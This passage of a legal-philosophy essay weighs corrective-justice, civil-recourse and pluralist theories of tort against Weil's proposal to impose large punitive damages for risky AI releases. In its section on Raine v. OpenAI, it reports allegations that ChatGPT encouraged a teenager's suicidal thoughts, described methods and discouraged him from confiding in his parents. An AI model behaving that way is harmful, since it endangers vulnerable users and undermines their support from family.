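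Another test of the economic account is whether it predicts how courts decide cases. Suppose someone carelessly damages the only bridge to an island, and the shops there lose their customers. Courts do not let the shops recover their lost sales. Posner's explanation is that the customers will spend their money elsewhere, so society as a whole loses nothing. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the shopkeepers could have recovered the same lost sales if they had owned the bridge, even though the customers would still have gone elsewhere. Ripstein's theory accounts for the difference, since damaging a bridge wrongs only its owner. It also accounts for the absence of a general duty to rescue. If a bystander could save a drowning stranger by throwing him a rope, the rescue would save one life whether or not the bystander had pushed him in, but only someone who pushed him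 has interfered with something that belongs to him, his own body.

Economists also point to American antitrust law, where private plaintiffs collect damages as a reward for enforcing a public policy. This example shows that a legal system can have private attorneys general, but not that tort plaintiffs are among them. A supporter of Weil's plan could still argue that if Congress can recruit private enforcers against monopolies, it could also recruit them against dangerous AI developers. The structural argument would give no reason to object to such a scheme, as long as it was not presented as ordinary tort law.

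The argument shows that deterrence leaves some things unexplained, but it is less successful in showing that corrective justice explains everything. Sheinman, in *Tort law and corrective justice*, objects that the primary duties of tort law, such as the duty not to injure people carelessly, have nothing fundamentally to do with corrective justice. Someone who drives carefully all her life complies with tort law without ever correcting anything. The objection is awkward for Coleman, whose principle takes effect only after a wrong. Ripstein can reply that, in his theory, the right a careless driver violates is the same right that later entitles the injured cyclist to damages, though he concedes that the word "corrective" is misleading.

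### Posner's definition of a wrong

Posner also answered the argument by accepting corrective justice and using economics to determine which acts are wrongful. Aristotle tells judges to rectify wrongful acts without regard to the parties' merits, but he does not say what makes an act wrongful. Posner (1981), in *The Concept of Corrective Justice in Recent Theories of Tort Law*, proposes that an act is wrongful if it reduces the wealth of society. If reading the message is worth $1 to the driver and has an expected cost of $100 to others, reading it makes society $99 poorer on average. Reading it is therefore wrongful, and corrective justice requires the driver to compensate the cyclist he hits.

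Weinrib rejects the division of labour because a remedy has to undo the same injustice that made it necessary. If the driver's fault is that he wasted society's resources, the injustice is to society, and the cyclist is only the person who happened to bear the loss. Paying her does not undo the waste. Economists treat a past injury as a sunk cost, which nothing can recover, so by Posner's own measure paying the $100,000 only moves money from one person to another. Shaw and Martin (1999), in *Aristotle and Posner on Corrective Justice*, likewise argue that Posner was wrong to claim Aristotle's idea for the economic theory of law.

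Weinrib's answer seems right within his own theory, but Coleman cannot use it so easily because he deliberately left the definition of wrongs to another theory, and Posner has offered one. Coleman could insist that a wrong must be a wrong to the person who suffers it, which would exclude a pure waste of resources, but he would then need a fuller account of wrongs than his principle provides.

Even if Posner is correct, his account supports only part of what Weil wants. A legislature could declare it wrongful to release an AI system whose expected harm exceeds its benefits, and the participants in Weil's clinical trial could then each recover the $100,000 they lost. But Posner's version of corrective justice would not entitle them to another $20 million each, because it still requires the court to correct the plaintiff's loss.

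### What the extra $81 billion would repair

The same problem is starker when a single plaintiff loses $10 million in a near miss and receives $81 billion in punitive damages. If the developer wronged her, corrective justice supports awarding her the $10 million. The rest reflects a risk of mass death that she shared with everyone else. Her own chance of dying was about one in a million, and if a life is valued at $10 million, that risk is worth about $10.

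It is hard to justify the $81 billion as $10 owed to each of the eight billion people the developer endangered, with the plaintiff collecting on their behalf. None of them appointed her, and none would have a claim on the money under Weil's plan. Ripstein would add that the developer owes them nothing, because it put their lives at risk without interfering with them, so on his account the $81 billion repairs no wrong.

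Weinrib (2003), in *Punishment and Disgorgement as Contract Remedies*, calls punitive damages a windfall because they do not correspond to anything the defendant took from the plaintiff, and says that they reward the plaintiff for acting as a private prosecutor. The article is mostly about contracts, but this argument applies to private law generally. Weinrib does not object to punishment as such. Someone who deliberately injures another person acts as though rights did not exist, which challenges the whole system of rights as well as harming the victim. The state should punish that challenge through a public prosecutor, with defined offences and a demanding standard of proof. A civil court must treat the plaintiff and defendant as equals, so it cannot give the defendant the same safeguards without unfairly disadvantaging the plaintiff. Weinrib does allow a plaintiff whose injurer acted with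 contempt to receive extra damages for the injury to her dignity. These may look punitive, but they compensate her for something she suffered.

Weil's $81 billion would not qualify as punishment in this sense either, because he would impose it on developers that showed no malice and may have taken every reasonable precaution. It is closer to a tax on risk that one injured person happens to collect. Sending part of the money to an AI safety fund, as he proposes, would reduce her windfall but make the award look even more like a tax.

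Weinrib also objects to raising a penalty for the sake of deterrence, drawing on one of Kant's examples. A shipwrecked sailor saves himself by pushing another man off a floating plank. The threat of execution cannot stop him, because he will certainly drown if he does nothing. A critic of Kant had suggested that a punishment worse than death might deter him. Weinrib replies that the penalty has to fit the wrong, and that increasing it to influence other people's behaviour "would treat the offender merely as a means". This objection also applies to Weil's award, but less strongly when the defendant is a company, because Kant was concerned with the dignity of persons and it isn't obvious that a corporation has dignity.

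Existing law does not fully support Weinrib. English courts have confined punitive damages to a few situations, a restriction he approves of. American courts award them more freely, and in 2002 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld $1 million against an insurer that had baselessly accused a policyholder of burning down her own house. The court's reasons were retribution, deterrence and denunciation. Ripstein says that his theory can treat some such decisions as errors, much as a logician treats a bad argument as a failed attempt at a good one. This is legitimate, but a theorist who does it often is no longer just describing what courts do. Other writers have tried to make room for punitive damages instead. Nezar (2011), in *Reconciling Punitive Damages with Tort Law's Normative Framework*, concedes that corrective justice has never satisfactorily explained them and proposes to add what he calls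 a moral accounting interest. *Contract Damages, Corrective Justice and Punishment* (2007), a reply to Weinrib, argues that punishment need not always be punishment by the state. Either proposal might justify making a wrongdoer answer more fully to the person he wronged, but it would take a further argument to make him answer to her for what might have happened to eight billion others.

### When nobody can repair the harm

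If corrective justice is about repair, it faces a difficulty even in ordinary cases, because money never really undoes a death or a crippling injury. Ripstein (2007), in *As if it had never happened*, accepts this limit and argues that damages restore the means to which the victim had a right, so that she can get on with her life, but do not cancel what she suffered. He also denies that a willingness to pay makes the injury acceptable, since the remedy "serves to repair the damage, not to license it". Corrective justice may seem not to apply to a catastrophe that leaves no one able to pay or no one to be paid. But a developer could not justify gambling with people's lives by setting aside enough money to compensate them, and it has no better excuse if the money would run out.

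Death is harder to fit into this account, because the person whose means the court should restore no longer exists. Jotwell's *What If a Moral Theory of Tort Requires Deterrence?* (2023), a review of work by the tort theorist Gregory Keating, explains that under the early common law a victim's claim died with her, and that the statutes that now let estates and relatives sue still generally provide no damages for the loss of life itself. Pressman observes that leaving out this loss might not be a mistake if tort law is backward-looking, since a dead person arguably cannot be compensated, but leads to too little deterrence if tort law is forward-looking.

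Williams (2012), in *Lost Life and Life Projects*, thinks that theories of justice can do better. A court could award damages for the lost life to the victim's estate, and her will would direct the money to the projects she wanted to outlast her. This would work after a disaster that killed a million people if the courts still functioned and the developer could pay. After human extinction, there would be no estates and no projects to continue.

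The right itself remains even when no remedy is possible. Weinrib's usual formula, in *Restitutionary Damages as Corrective Justice*, is that a remedy undoes the injustice "to the extent possible", and if nothing can be undone, the injustice is no smaller. Kant's sailor did wrong in pushing the other man off the plank even though no court should punish him for it. Gardner reaches a similar result by comparing the duty to pay damages to the duty of someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch at noon and is running late. The reason to be there at noon is still a reason to arrive at 12:15, which is the next best thing. Likewise, the reasons for paying damages are the reasons for not causing the loss. A developer that destroyed humanity would have no next best thing to do, but the reasons against destroying humanity would have applied all along.

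In Weinrib's Kantian account, the state exists partly to guarantee everyone's rights before anyone violates them, which takes "the prospective deterrence of future wrongdoing" as well as the correction of past wrongs. He therefore welcomes liability's deterrent effect. He insists only that courts first decide what counts as a wrong and what would repair it, without adjusting either answer to strengthen deterrence. Weil's formula adjusts the remedy for that purpose, so Weinrib would reject it while agreeing that the state must protect people from being killed. He does not say how the state should do this, but nothing in his argument restricts it to lawsuits. Criminal penalties or safety inspections would not require a court to treat one plaintiff as having suffered everyone's loss.

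A theory built on pairs of people is less helpful in deciding how much protection is enough. For Ripstein, conduct is careless if it is too likely to damage another person's means, regardless of how bad the damage would be for her or what it would cost to avoid it. In Weil's example, releasing the system gives each person about a one in a million chance of being killed by it. A court that considered the developer's relation to each person separately might well conclude that the developer had not been careless towards anyone. The risk looks intolerable only when it is added up across eight billion people, and a judge deciding what one party owes another has no reason to add it up.

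## Civil recourse and the victim's power to respond

John Goldberg of Harvard and Benjamin Zipursky of Fordham defend civil recourse theory, which holds that a tort is a legal wrong one person does to another, and that the state gives the victim a power to act against the wrongdoer through the courts. If a texting driver breaks a cyclist's leg, Goldberg and Zipursky focus on what the cyclist may do about the driver, whereas corrective-justice theorists focus on what the driver must do for the cyclist. Zipursky introduced civil recourse theory in 1998, and he and Goldberg set it out in *Torts as Wrongs* (2010) and, at book length, in *Recognizing Wrongs* (2020).

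### A power instead of a duty

Zipursky (2012), in *Palsgraf, Punitive Damages, and Preemption*, starts from a presumption against liability. People are normally entitled not to have others enforce demands against them through the state, so the cyclist needs a justification for using the courts to take the driver's money. Her justification is that he broke a legal rule about how to treat her. The state forbids her to take revenge or help herself to his savings, but it should not leave her without any way to respond to him, so it lets her sue in tort.

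The wrongs here are legal ones. The farmer whose hayrick burned his neighbour's cottages did his best and perhaps deserved no moral blame, but he still took less care than the law required. A bystander who watches a stranger drown may be contemptible, but he has usually committed no tort.

Suppose the cyclist never sues. On Coleman's view, the driver has not performed a duty. Zipursky, who is closer to Ripstein here, holds that the driver wronged her and that the law let her choose whether to make him answer for it.

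Corrective-justice and civil-recourse theories differ more over what the victim can get. Under corrective justice, tort law exists to repair her loss, so the loss sets the limit. Under civil recourse, it exists to let her respond to a wrong, and full compensation is only the usual response. For example, someone whose garden fills with smoke from a neighbour's factory can typically obtain an injunction, a court order to stop, and victims of deliberate cruelty can sometimes recover more than they lost. Zipursky separates the right to proceed against a wrongdoer from the choice of remedy, which makes his theory more flexible than Weinrib's and, at first sight, more compatible with a proposal like Weil's.

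### The parcel on the platform

Goldberg and Zipursky build on *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad*, which New York's highest court decided in 1928. Two of the railroad's guards helped a man who was running to board a departing train, and the jury apparently believed that one of them had pushed him carelessly. The man dropped a parcel of explosives wrapped in newspaper, which went off when it hit the tracks. The blast knocked heavy metal scales onto Helen Palsgraf, who was standing further along the platform. She sued the railroad for negligence and won before a jury and then, by a divided vote, on appeal, but the highest court rejected her claim by four votes to three.

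Benjamin Cardozo's majority opinion is puzzling because, as Zipursky reads it, Cardozo disputed none of the four elements of negligence. Railroads owe people in their stations reasonable care, Cardozo was willing to assume that the guard had been careless, and the guard's push did lead to the plaintiff's injury. Her claim failed because the guard had not breached the duty of care owed to her. Any carelessness was towards the passenger he pushed and that passenger's belongings, and nobody could have foreseen that a bundle wrapped in newspaper would endanger a woman down the platform. Cardozo wrote that the plaintiff must show "'a wrong' to herself."

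Zipursky explains the idea by comparing littering with battery. A person who drops litter breaks a rule but wrongs nobody in particular, whereas a person who throws a grenade into a crowded house breaks a separate duty to each person inside. Cardozo thought carelessness also breaks duties owed to particular people. William Andrews, in dissent, thought everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large, and that the court should have asked only whether the push was too remote a cause of the injury.

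Goldberg and Zipursky take Cardozo's answer to show that the power to sue in tort belongs only to someone whom the defendant wronged. Mrs Palsgraf was hurt through no fault of her own, and a verdict for her would have given railroads a reason to train their guards better. If courts wanted private citizens to enforce a general rule against carelessness, her claim would have been as good as the passenger's, but she lost because the railroad had not wronged her.

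A participant in Weil's clinical trial has a stronger claim than Mrs Palsgraf had, because a developer that carelessly releases an untrustworthy AI system can foresee harm to the people who deal with it. The participant can therefore show a wrong to herself, and *Palsgraf* does not prevent her from recovering the $100,000 she lost. The further $20 million is harder to justify because it reflects danger to people outside the trial, and Cardozo denied that a tort victim sues "to vindicate an interest invaded in the person of another".

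### Hylton's reading of the case

In *New Private Law Theory and Tort Law*, a reply to Zipursky, the economically minded torts scholar Hylton argues that *Palsgraf* is obviously about proximate cause, the doctrine that lets careless defendants off when the injury was too remote or unforeseeable. Cardozo did write that causation was foreign to the case, but Hylton regards this as tactical. Juries normally decided foreseeability, and their verdicts were hard to predict. Cardozo wanted judges to be able to decide cases like this one themselves. Some courts might have objected if he had admitted taking the issue away from juries, so he wrote as though juries had never decided it.

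Hylton also doubts that Cardozo had a general theory of tort law. In a 1934 case about a collision at a railway crossing, Cardozo rejected Holmes's rule that a motorist must always stop, look and listen for a train, and suggested that juries should decide such heavily factual questions. But in his earlier *Palsgraf* opinion, Cardozo had himself taken roughly the same kind of question away from the jury.

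Hylton's more important argument is that theorists do not need the concept of relational duties. Whether the railroad wronged Mrs Palsgraf depends on whether it could have foreseen hurting her, so liability depends on foreseeability, as Holmes had said. Hylton cites a survey of 51 American jurisdictions by the law professor Jonathan Cardi, which found no court that treats relationality as the main basis of its analysis of duty.

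Hylton warns persuasively against basing a theory on one judge's opinion, but foreseeability explains less than he suggests. The guard could perhaps have foreseen harm to the passenger, but that did not help Mrs Palsgraf, because he had to foresee harm to her. The test therefore still depends on a relation between the defendant and the plaintiff. Hylton even says he does not find it controversial that a plaintiff must complain of a wrong to herself, and the objection to Weil's award needs little more.

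Hylton offers an example that could help Weil. A gunman sprays bullets into a dance hall with 100 people inside and hits only one. All 100 were foreseeable victims, so under Cardozo's test in *Palsgraf* the gunman breached a duty to each of them. Hylton concludes that a court would not contradict *Palsgraf* if it increased the wounded dancer's punitive damages because of the danger to the other 99. In a similar way, a developer that carelessly releases a system capable of killing everyone endangers eight billion people.

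Goldberg and Zipursky could accept all of this except the conclusion. They think an injury is part of every tort, so a dancer whom the bullets missed has no negligence claim, however badly the gunman behaved towards her. She might have a different claim, for instance because he deliberately put her in fear of being shot, but only she could decide whether to pursue it, and the wounded dancer couldn't collect on it. The example shows that the gunman owed duties to everyone in the hall, but it leaves open who may enforce them.

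### Two conceptions of punitive damages

Civil recourse theorists do not limit victims to repair, so they can make room for punitive damages, which Weinrib cannot. Zipursky distinguishes two conceptions of these damages. On the older one, private redress, the extra money is part of the victim's own response to the wrong. In the typical early English case, the defendant had insulted the plaintiff, and juries let her recover more than her loss because he had treated her high-handedly. How far a victim may go depends on the wrong, and she may set out to hurt the wrongdoer in return only if he acted wilfully or with flagrant disregard for her. A patient whom a wealthy surgeon carelessly paralyses may want revenge just as badly, but the law does not let her take it. On this account, the state "is empowering a private tort plaintiff to be punitive" rather than punishing anyone itself.

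The newer conception treats punitive damages as a sanction for non-compliance. The defendant has broken a legal rule, and the jury chooses a sum to make this defendant and others obey it. The plaintiff acts as a private attorney general by bringing the misconduct to the jury's attention. Zipursky associates this conception with the growth of product liability in the later twentieth century, when plaintiffs began to win punitive damages from large companies for dangerous designs and missing warnings. In the best-known case, over the Ford Pinto, a jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which was later reduced to $3.5 million. Supporters of such awards argued that the state often failed to prosecute companies and that private plaintiffs could fill the gap.

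Legislatures have since changed the procedure in ways that suit a public penalty. Most states came to require clear and convincing evidence for punitive damages, instead of the usual standard of more likely than not, and many decide them in a separate phase of the trial. Some states take a share of the money, and an Oregon statute that Zipursky cites left the winning plaintiff only 30%. But Zipursky thinks both conceptions survive in American law. Courts still require wilful or wanton conduct and still deny punitive damages to a plaintiff who has won no compensation, and most states let her keep the whole award.

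Weil's award has very little in common with private redress. He would not require wilful conduct, and he would send part of the money to a safety fund. The clearest evidence is how little the sum depends on what happened to the plaintiff. In the clinical trial, 100 participants each lose $100,000 and receive $20 million in punitive damages. If each had lost $200,000, they would still receive $20 million each, because the formula divides a fixed $2 billion according to their shares of the total loss. If the trial had enrolled only ten people, each would receive $200 million, although none of them had suffered a worse wrong. Dividing the money this way makes sense for a government that wants to collect $2 billion and needs somebody to bring the case, but a victim responding to what a developer did to her has no reason to demand ten times as much because it hurt fewer other people.

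The participant is therefore a private attorney general. But the award does not fully fit Zipursky's second conception, because a sanction for non-compliance presupposes that the defendant broke a rule. Under strict liability, Weil's developer might have to pay despite complying with every rule.

Zipursky thinks that what the US Constitution requires depends on whether a plaintiff is seeking redress for her own injury or enforcing public policy. Criminal and regulatory penalties must meet fairly strict standards of due process, and he gives three reasons why courts have never applied the same standards to ordinary tort suits. The amount the defendant may have to pay is tied to the plaintiff's injury. Precedent and social custom limit the wrongs that judges can recognise. And the plaintiff has rights in the case too, so every extra protection for the defendant reduces her chance of redress.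 These reasons are much weaker when a plaintiff enforces public policy, and Zipursky thinks the defendant should then have better notice of which conduct will bring a penalty, a clearer range of possible penalties and firmer guidance for the jury. He uses the distinction to explain *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), in which the Supreme Court held that juries may not punish a defendant for harm to people outside the suit.

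Weil's formula would give juries more guidance than they usually get, but it would give developers little notice of how much they might owe. In his example of a single plaintiff, the award falls from $81 billion to $9 billion if the jury thinks extinction is ten times less likely. A developer could not know in advance which estimate a jury would prefer, and the plaintiff's injury would not help it predict the award.

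None of this shows that a state should reject Weil's plan. Zipursky describes his account as interpretive, not normative, and says there may be persuasive arguments for moving tort law towards a private attorney general system. He objects to courts adopting the new purpose while keeping procedures designed for the old one.

### The Raine family's suit

The suit over Adam Raine's death is much closer to what Goldberg and Zipursky have in mind. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025, about four months after Adam died at sixteen. According to *Raine v. OpenAI*, an encyclopedia article on the case, his parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, told him about methods and dissuaded him from confiding in them. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)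 reports claims for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence, and an allegation that OpenAI had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. On the day of the filing, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve and said its top priority was "making sure ChatGPT doesn't make a hard moment worse".

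Civil recourse theory easily accommodates the core of this complaint, that a company failed a particular boy who was using its product. Cardozo's opinion in *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916) helps explain why the company owed him care. Cardozo held that Buick owed a duty to the man driving its car, even though it had no contract with him. In Zipursky's reading, this was because a manufacturer knows that customers rely on its safety checks instead of making their own. A teenager cannot test a chatbot for dangerous replies before confiding in it, and its developer knows this.

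The theory could allow punitive damages here too. If a jury believed that OpenAI knew how to interrupt such conversations and deliberately left users like Adam unprotected, it might find wilful disregard for his safety. The extra damages would reflect how the company had treated him. They would also worry other developers, but under the theory that is no reason to withhold them.

Some parts of the case fit the theory less well. OpenAI allegedly wronged Adam, but his parents are seeking damages for his death. Andrews used wrongful-death suits as evidence against Cardozo, since the relatives who bring them sue over an injury to somebody else. Zipursky thinks they support Cardozo, because the common law refused these claims and legislatures had to create them by statute. The products liability claim does not require proof of carelessness, but Goldberg and Zipursky can still say that a company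 wrongs a user when it sells him a dangerously defective product and the defect injures him.

By August 2026 the case was still in its preliminary stages. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported in February that a judge had agreed to coordinate 12 suits and had paused them until a trial judge took over. The Tech Justice Law Project, one of the groups representing the Raines, says in its *Case Update* that the suits arise from OpenAI's GPT-4o model and share enough questions of law and fact for one court to manage them together. In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers and warned them to avoid undue disagreement and delay, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

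In October 2026, eight state attorneys general also filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix 2026) discusses them alongside five new complaints from private plaintiffs. An attorney general sues on behalf of the state and does not have to show that OpenAI wronged her personally.

In a near-miss case, a private plaintiff would seek both redress for a wrong and damages for the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the flaw behind ChatGPT's replies to Adam had also created a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe. His parents' claim for his death would be just as strong, and the theory would support it for the same reasons. Under Weil's plan, they would also receive a sum that depended on the size of that chance. If later tests showed that the chance had been ten times smaller, the sum would fall by nine tenths, even though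 OpenAI had treated Adam just as badly. This part of the award does not fit the theory. A state attorney general with the necessary legal authority could seek the same sum without presenting it as a response to one boy's death.

### Critics and replies

The ChatGPT litigation involves 12 families, one product and a steering committee of lawyers, so it does not much resemble a dispute between a driver and a cyclist. Several critics think Goldberg and Zipursky have the wrong picture of modern tort law. Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, made this objection in her 2021 review of *Recognizing Wrongs*, titled *Modern Tort Law: Preventing Harms, Not Recognizing Wrongs*. Her earlier article, *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages* (2003), proposed treating part of some punitive awards as compensation for harm that the defendant did to people outside the suit. If she is right,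 a tort plaintiff can properly collect money for harm to strangers. But her proposal concerns strangers who have been harmed, and in a near-miss case almost everyone whose danger increases the award is unhurt.

Rustad (2013), in *Twenty-First Century Tort Theories*, complains that civil recourse theory shrinks tort law's public purposes. He quotes Goldberg and Zipursky's statement that "Tort is not a system for deterring antisocial conduct". He thinks they spend too long on classic appellate opinions and too little on how courts and agencies cope with oil spills, climate change or software that enables cybercrime. He also says they cannot explain where new wrongs come from, or why old ones such as seduction disappear. This is a fair challenge in AI cases. The court hearing the Raines' case will have to decide how much care a chatbot's developer owes a distressed user, and it can't derive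 the answer from the fact that the duty is relational.

Rustad is less convincing when he points out that Richard Posner found only 19 judicial opinions citing Goldberg and Zipursky's work on civil recourse. Goldberg and Zipursky claim to describe how judges already reason, and judges can reason that way without having read their work.

Calnan (2012), in *The Distorted Reality of Civil Recourse Theory*, is a more sympathetic critic. He agrees with Goldberg and Zipursky that early tort law was essentially a law of wrongs, but thinks they underestimate how much it has changed. From the late nineteenth century, scholars and judges who saw law as a tool of social policy reworked its concepts, producing what he describes as a patchwork of moral and practical aims. He accuses Goldberg and Zipursky of ignoring the policy reasoning inside negligence law and playing down strict liability. They concede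 that strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities may be a true exception to their account, but reply that it "sits at the margin of tort law". Weil wants to add advanced AI to this category. If he succeeded, the exception would cover one of the world's largest industries and would be hard to call marginal.

Calnan suggests that Goldberg and Zipursky defend their theory as a proposal for restoring rights and wrongs to tort law, rather than present it as a description. An opponent of Weil's plan might be wise to do the same, since a description of tort law gives a legislature no reason to leave it unchanged.

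Goldberg and Zipursky's replies concede less than their critics want, but do not deny that tort law has a public side. Zipursky says that tort law contains rules that courts lay down to guide conduct, in step with social norms, and that twentieth-century scholars paid too little attention to this function. This also begins to answer Rustad's question about new wrongs. In *MacPherson*, Cardozo extended a manufacturer's duty of care to people who had not bought directly from it because he understood how they depended on the manufacturer, and a court could reason about chatbots in the same way.

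Civil recourse theorists can also welcome deterrence as an effect of tort law. Zipursky notes that many early courts expected punitive damages to discourage other wrongdoers, but he insists that the ground for the award was the plaintiff's right to redress, not this benefit to the community. A judge who accepts this distinction can be glad if a verdict for the Raines makes other companies more careful, but cannot increase the damages for that purpose.

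This reply is stronger for compensatory damages than for punitive ones. Zipursky himself says that many states already treat punitive damages partly as a public penalty. Where a state keeps most of the money, a civil recourse theorist cannot object that Weil would be the first to turn plaintiffs into enforcers. She can reply that those states still require wilful or reckless conduct before they punish a defendant, whereas Weil would drop that requirement and impose a penalty that reflects a disaster that had not happened.

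## Theories that combine justice between the parties with public safety

Many tort scholars refuse to choose between deterrence and justice. Simons, one of the drafters of the latest Restatement's volume on intentional torts, sees no reason why theorists must look for a single principle, and suggests that justifying tort law may take several rights, principles and values. This position is too general to settle questions about AI. Someone who cares about both justice and safety still has to decide whether a court should award an extra $20 million, to reflect a danger to the public, to a clinical-trial participant who lost $100,000.

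### Corrective justice as an incomplete answer

The Oxford philosopher John Gardner distinguished what a court does when it makes the texting driver pay the cyclist from the state's reasons for running such courts. He agreed with corrective-justice theorists about what the court does, but in *What Is Tort Law For?* (2011) he concluded that corrective justice cannot fully explain what tort law is for. States leave many duties of repair unenforced, such as a man's duty to at least apologize to a friend after missing lunch with her. Courts also cost money that could pay for schools. A defender of tort law therefore needs reasons for enforcing these duties and not others, and reducing road injuries may be one of them.

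On a view like Gardner's, a legislature can maintain tort law for the sake of safety while judges decide each suit by what the defendant owes the plaintiff. Similarly, governments fund hospitals partly because healthy people work and pay taxes, but that does not mean surgeons should treat the highest earners first. The extra $20 million would still look out of place, because the participant's loss does not explain it. But a pluralist cannot dismiss the award as incoherent, as Weinrib would. She has to weigh the departure from corrective justice against the benefits it brings, and ask whether something else would bring the same benefits with less of a departure.

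### The case and the structure

Guido Calabresi, a federal appeals judge, helped to found the deterrence view with his book on accident costs. In *On Tort Law's Dualisms*, Calabresi and Smith (2022) address Sharkey's dispute with Goldberg and Zipursky over whether tort law prevents harms or redresses wrongs. They argue that both sides are right, but at different levels. In an individual case, a court normally asks whether the defendant wronged the plaintiff and what redress she should have. At the structural level, somebody has to decide which conduct counts as a wrong. That decision usually reflects society's regulatory needs, and often a wish to place liability on whoever could have avoided the harm most cheaply. Courts make such decisions occasionally, while legislatures and agencies make them all the time.

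John Rawls proposed a similar division of labour for criminal punishment in 1955. A legislator may want a system of punishment because it reduces crime, but a judge sentences a particular man because he broke the law. This division suits part of Weil's plan. A legislature could decide, for reasons of public safety, that anyone who deploys the most capable AI systems must pay for the injuries those systems cause. The court hearing the trial participant's claim would then ask only whether the system had injured her and what she had lost.

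Weil's punitive damages fit much less well, because a jury would have to estimate the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe to calculate them. That brings a structural question into an individual case. Calabresi and Smith do not discuss such awards, and they could reply that courts sometimes decide structural questions. A legislature could also spare the jury this estimate by setting a charge for each release in advance. But it would then be hard to see why the government should wait until someone is hurt to collect the money, or why the injured person should keep it.

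Calabresi and Smith add that the wrongs courts already recognise also help to shape people's values, and therefore what people consider cheap or costly. Suppose courts held for twenty years that releasing an untested system wrongs the people it injures. Engineers and investors might come to find such a release shameful, and a delay that once looked expensive might look like a normal business expense. This would be a kind of deterrence, but it would depend on people taking the language of wrongs seriously. A damages award that everyone saw as a tax might not have the same effect.

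Another approach applies each aim to a different kind of activity. Stein (2017), in *The Domain of Torts*, argues that courts promote fairness and corrective justice when the benefit of a harmful activity is private. When the benefit is public, they apply the Learned Hand formula, under which a defendant avoids liability if the precautions would have cost more than the harm they could be expected to prevent. This gives judges clearer guidance than most pluralist theories do, but a single AI system can have both kinds of benefit. A system that designs drugs makes money for its developer and may also cure people who never pay the developer anything. A court following Stein would have to decide which benefit mattered more before it could choose between corrective justice and the Hand formula.

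### Regulation as a by-product of private suits

Kysar (2018), in *The Public Life of Private Law*, argues that a private suit can regulate risk remarkably well when the court sticks to the traditional task of deciding whether one party wronged another. The usual complaint is that tort law is a clumsy form of regulation. Kysar thinks this complaint overlooks the history of tort law, which was not designed to regulate.

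Kysar's evidence comes from litigation in Oregon that preceded modern environmental law. Fruit growers sued Harvey Aluminum over fluoride that was damaging their orchards, and in 1963 a federal court required the company to install better pollution controls. The growers had to show only that the company was fouling their land, not how clean Oregon's air should be, and everyone else downwind benefited when it had to stop. Kysar wonders whether the growers would have done as well if the company had not also behaved badly during the litigation, so the case may not generalize. In 1970, however, New York's highest court let a cement plant go on covering its neighbours in dust as long as it paid them for the damage, partly because the judges thought that controlling air pollution was the government's job.

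Lawsuits can also prompt other branches of government to act, which Kysar calls their catalytic potential. This may already be happening with chatbots. Ramakrishnan reports that legislatures have begun to consider and pass new liability rules for AI developers, mostly aimed at harms such as chatbot-induced suicides. California, for instance, now lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. The lawsuits may not have caused this legislation, since newspapers were reporting the same deaths. Such suits also seem limited as a way to prompt action against catastrophe, because they draw attention to injuries that have already happened, and a catastrophe would give legislators no such warning.

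If Kysar is right, there is a practical reason to be wary of Weil's formula, apart from any theory of justice. The growers' claim was persuasive because the company had damaged their property. *Policy and Relationality in Tort Law* (2025) argues more generally that tort law has to respond to policy concerns but can do so only within limits, because it claims its moral authority from the relation between the parties. A company can dispute an order to stop poisoning an orchard, but it would struggle to argue that the orchard's owner had no right to complain. It could make that argument against a trial participant who demanded $20 million for a danger to the whole world.

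The Oregon remedy also suggests how private law might prevent harm without inflated damages. A court can sometimes order a defendant to stop before he injures anyone if money would be an inadequate remedy, as it clearly would be for human extinction. But the plaintiff normally has to show that the harm is imminent or very likely. Fluoride was reaching the orchards every season, whereas the developer in Weil's example creates a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, and courts are unlikely to stop a release on that basis.

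### Liability without a wrong to the plaintiff

The theories so far do not dispute the objection's premise that a tort is a wrong to the person who sues. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *What Is a Tort?*, rejects it. He agrees with Weinrib, Goldberg and Zipursky that tort law is mainly about ordinary morality, not social welfare, so his criticism is more awkward for them than an economist's would be. In his view, negligence, battery and other torts are rules that roughly identify when one person is morally responsible for infringing another's right against injury and therefore has to compensate her, even if he did not mistreat her.

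Ramakrishnan's argument relies on a distinction between duties and rights. Whether someone breaches a duty of care depends on what he could have known, but whether he infringes a right depends on what actually happens. For example, a factory owner carelessly releases toxic fumes that endanger nearby residents and a neighbouring field. He has excellent but misleading evidence that the field's owner holds shares in his business and has happily agreed to the risk. The fumes ruin her field. He was careless towards the residents but not towards her, since he had every reason to think she consented. Yet surely he must pay for the field. Ramakrishnan's explanation is that the factory owner culpably risked this kind of damage and infringed a right that she turned out to hold.

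The doctrine of transferred intent is further evidence. If a gunman shoots at one man, misses, and hits a woman behind some bushes whom he had no reason to expect there, courts hold him liable to her for battery by pretending that he intended to hit her. On Cardozo's reasoning in *Palsgraf*, her claim should face the same difficulty as Mrs Palsgraf's, because nobody could have foreseen danger to her. Cardozo suggested that shooting is so dangerous that a gunman must answer for injuring almost anyone who comes within range. Ramakrishnan therefore changes the facts so that the gunman is not careless towards the victim. He searches the area carefully because he wants no other victims, but someone else has buried a woman alive beneath it, and the police are on their way to dig her out. The bullet goes into the ground and kills her. Her estate still seems to have a strong claim against him.

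Ramakrishnan concludes that the more culpable someone is, the less foreseeable an injury needs to be before they must pay for it. This explains why the gunman is liable and the railroad, whose guard was at most a little careless, was not. He concedes that such a clean test case is unlikely to reach a court. His evidence is therefore largely a moral intuition and a guess about what judges would do, and some of Cardozo's followers would rather give up transferred intent than *Palsgraf*.

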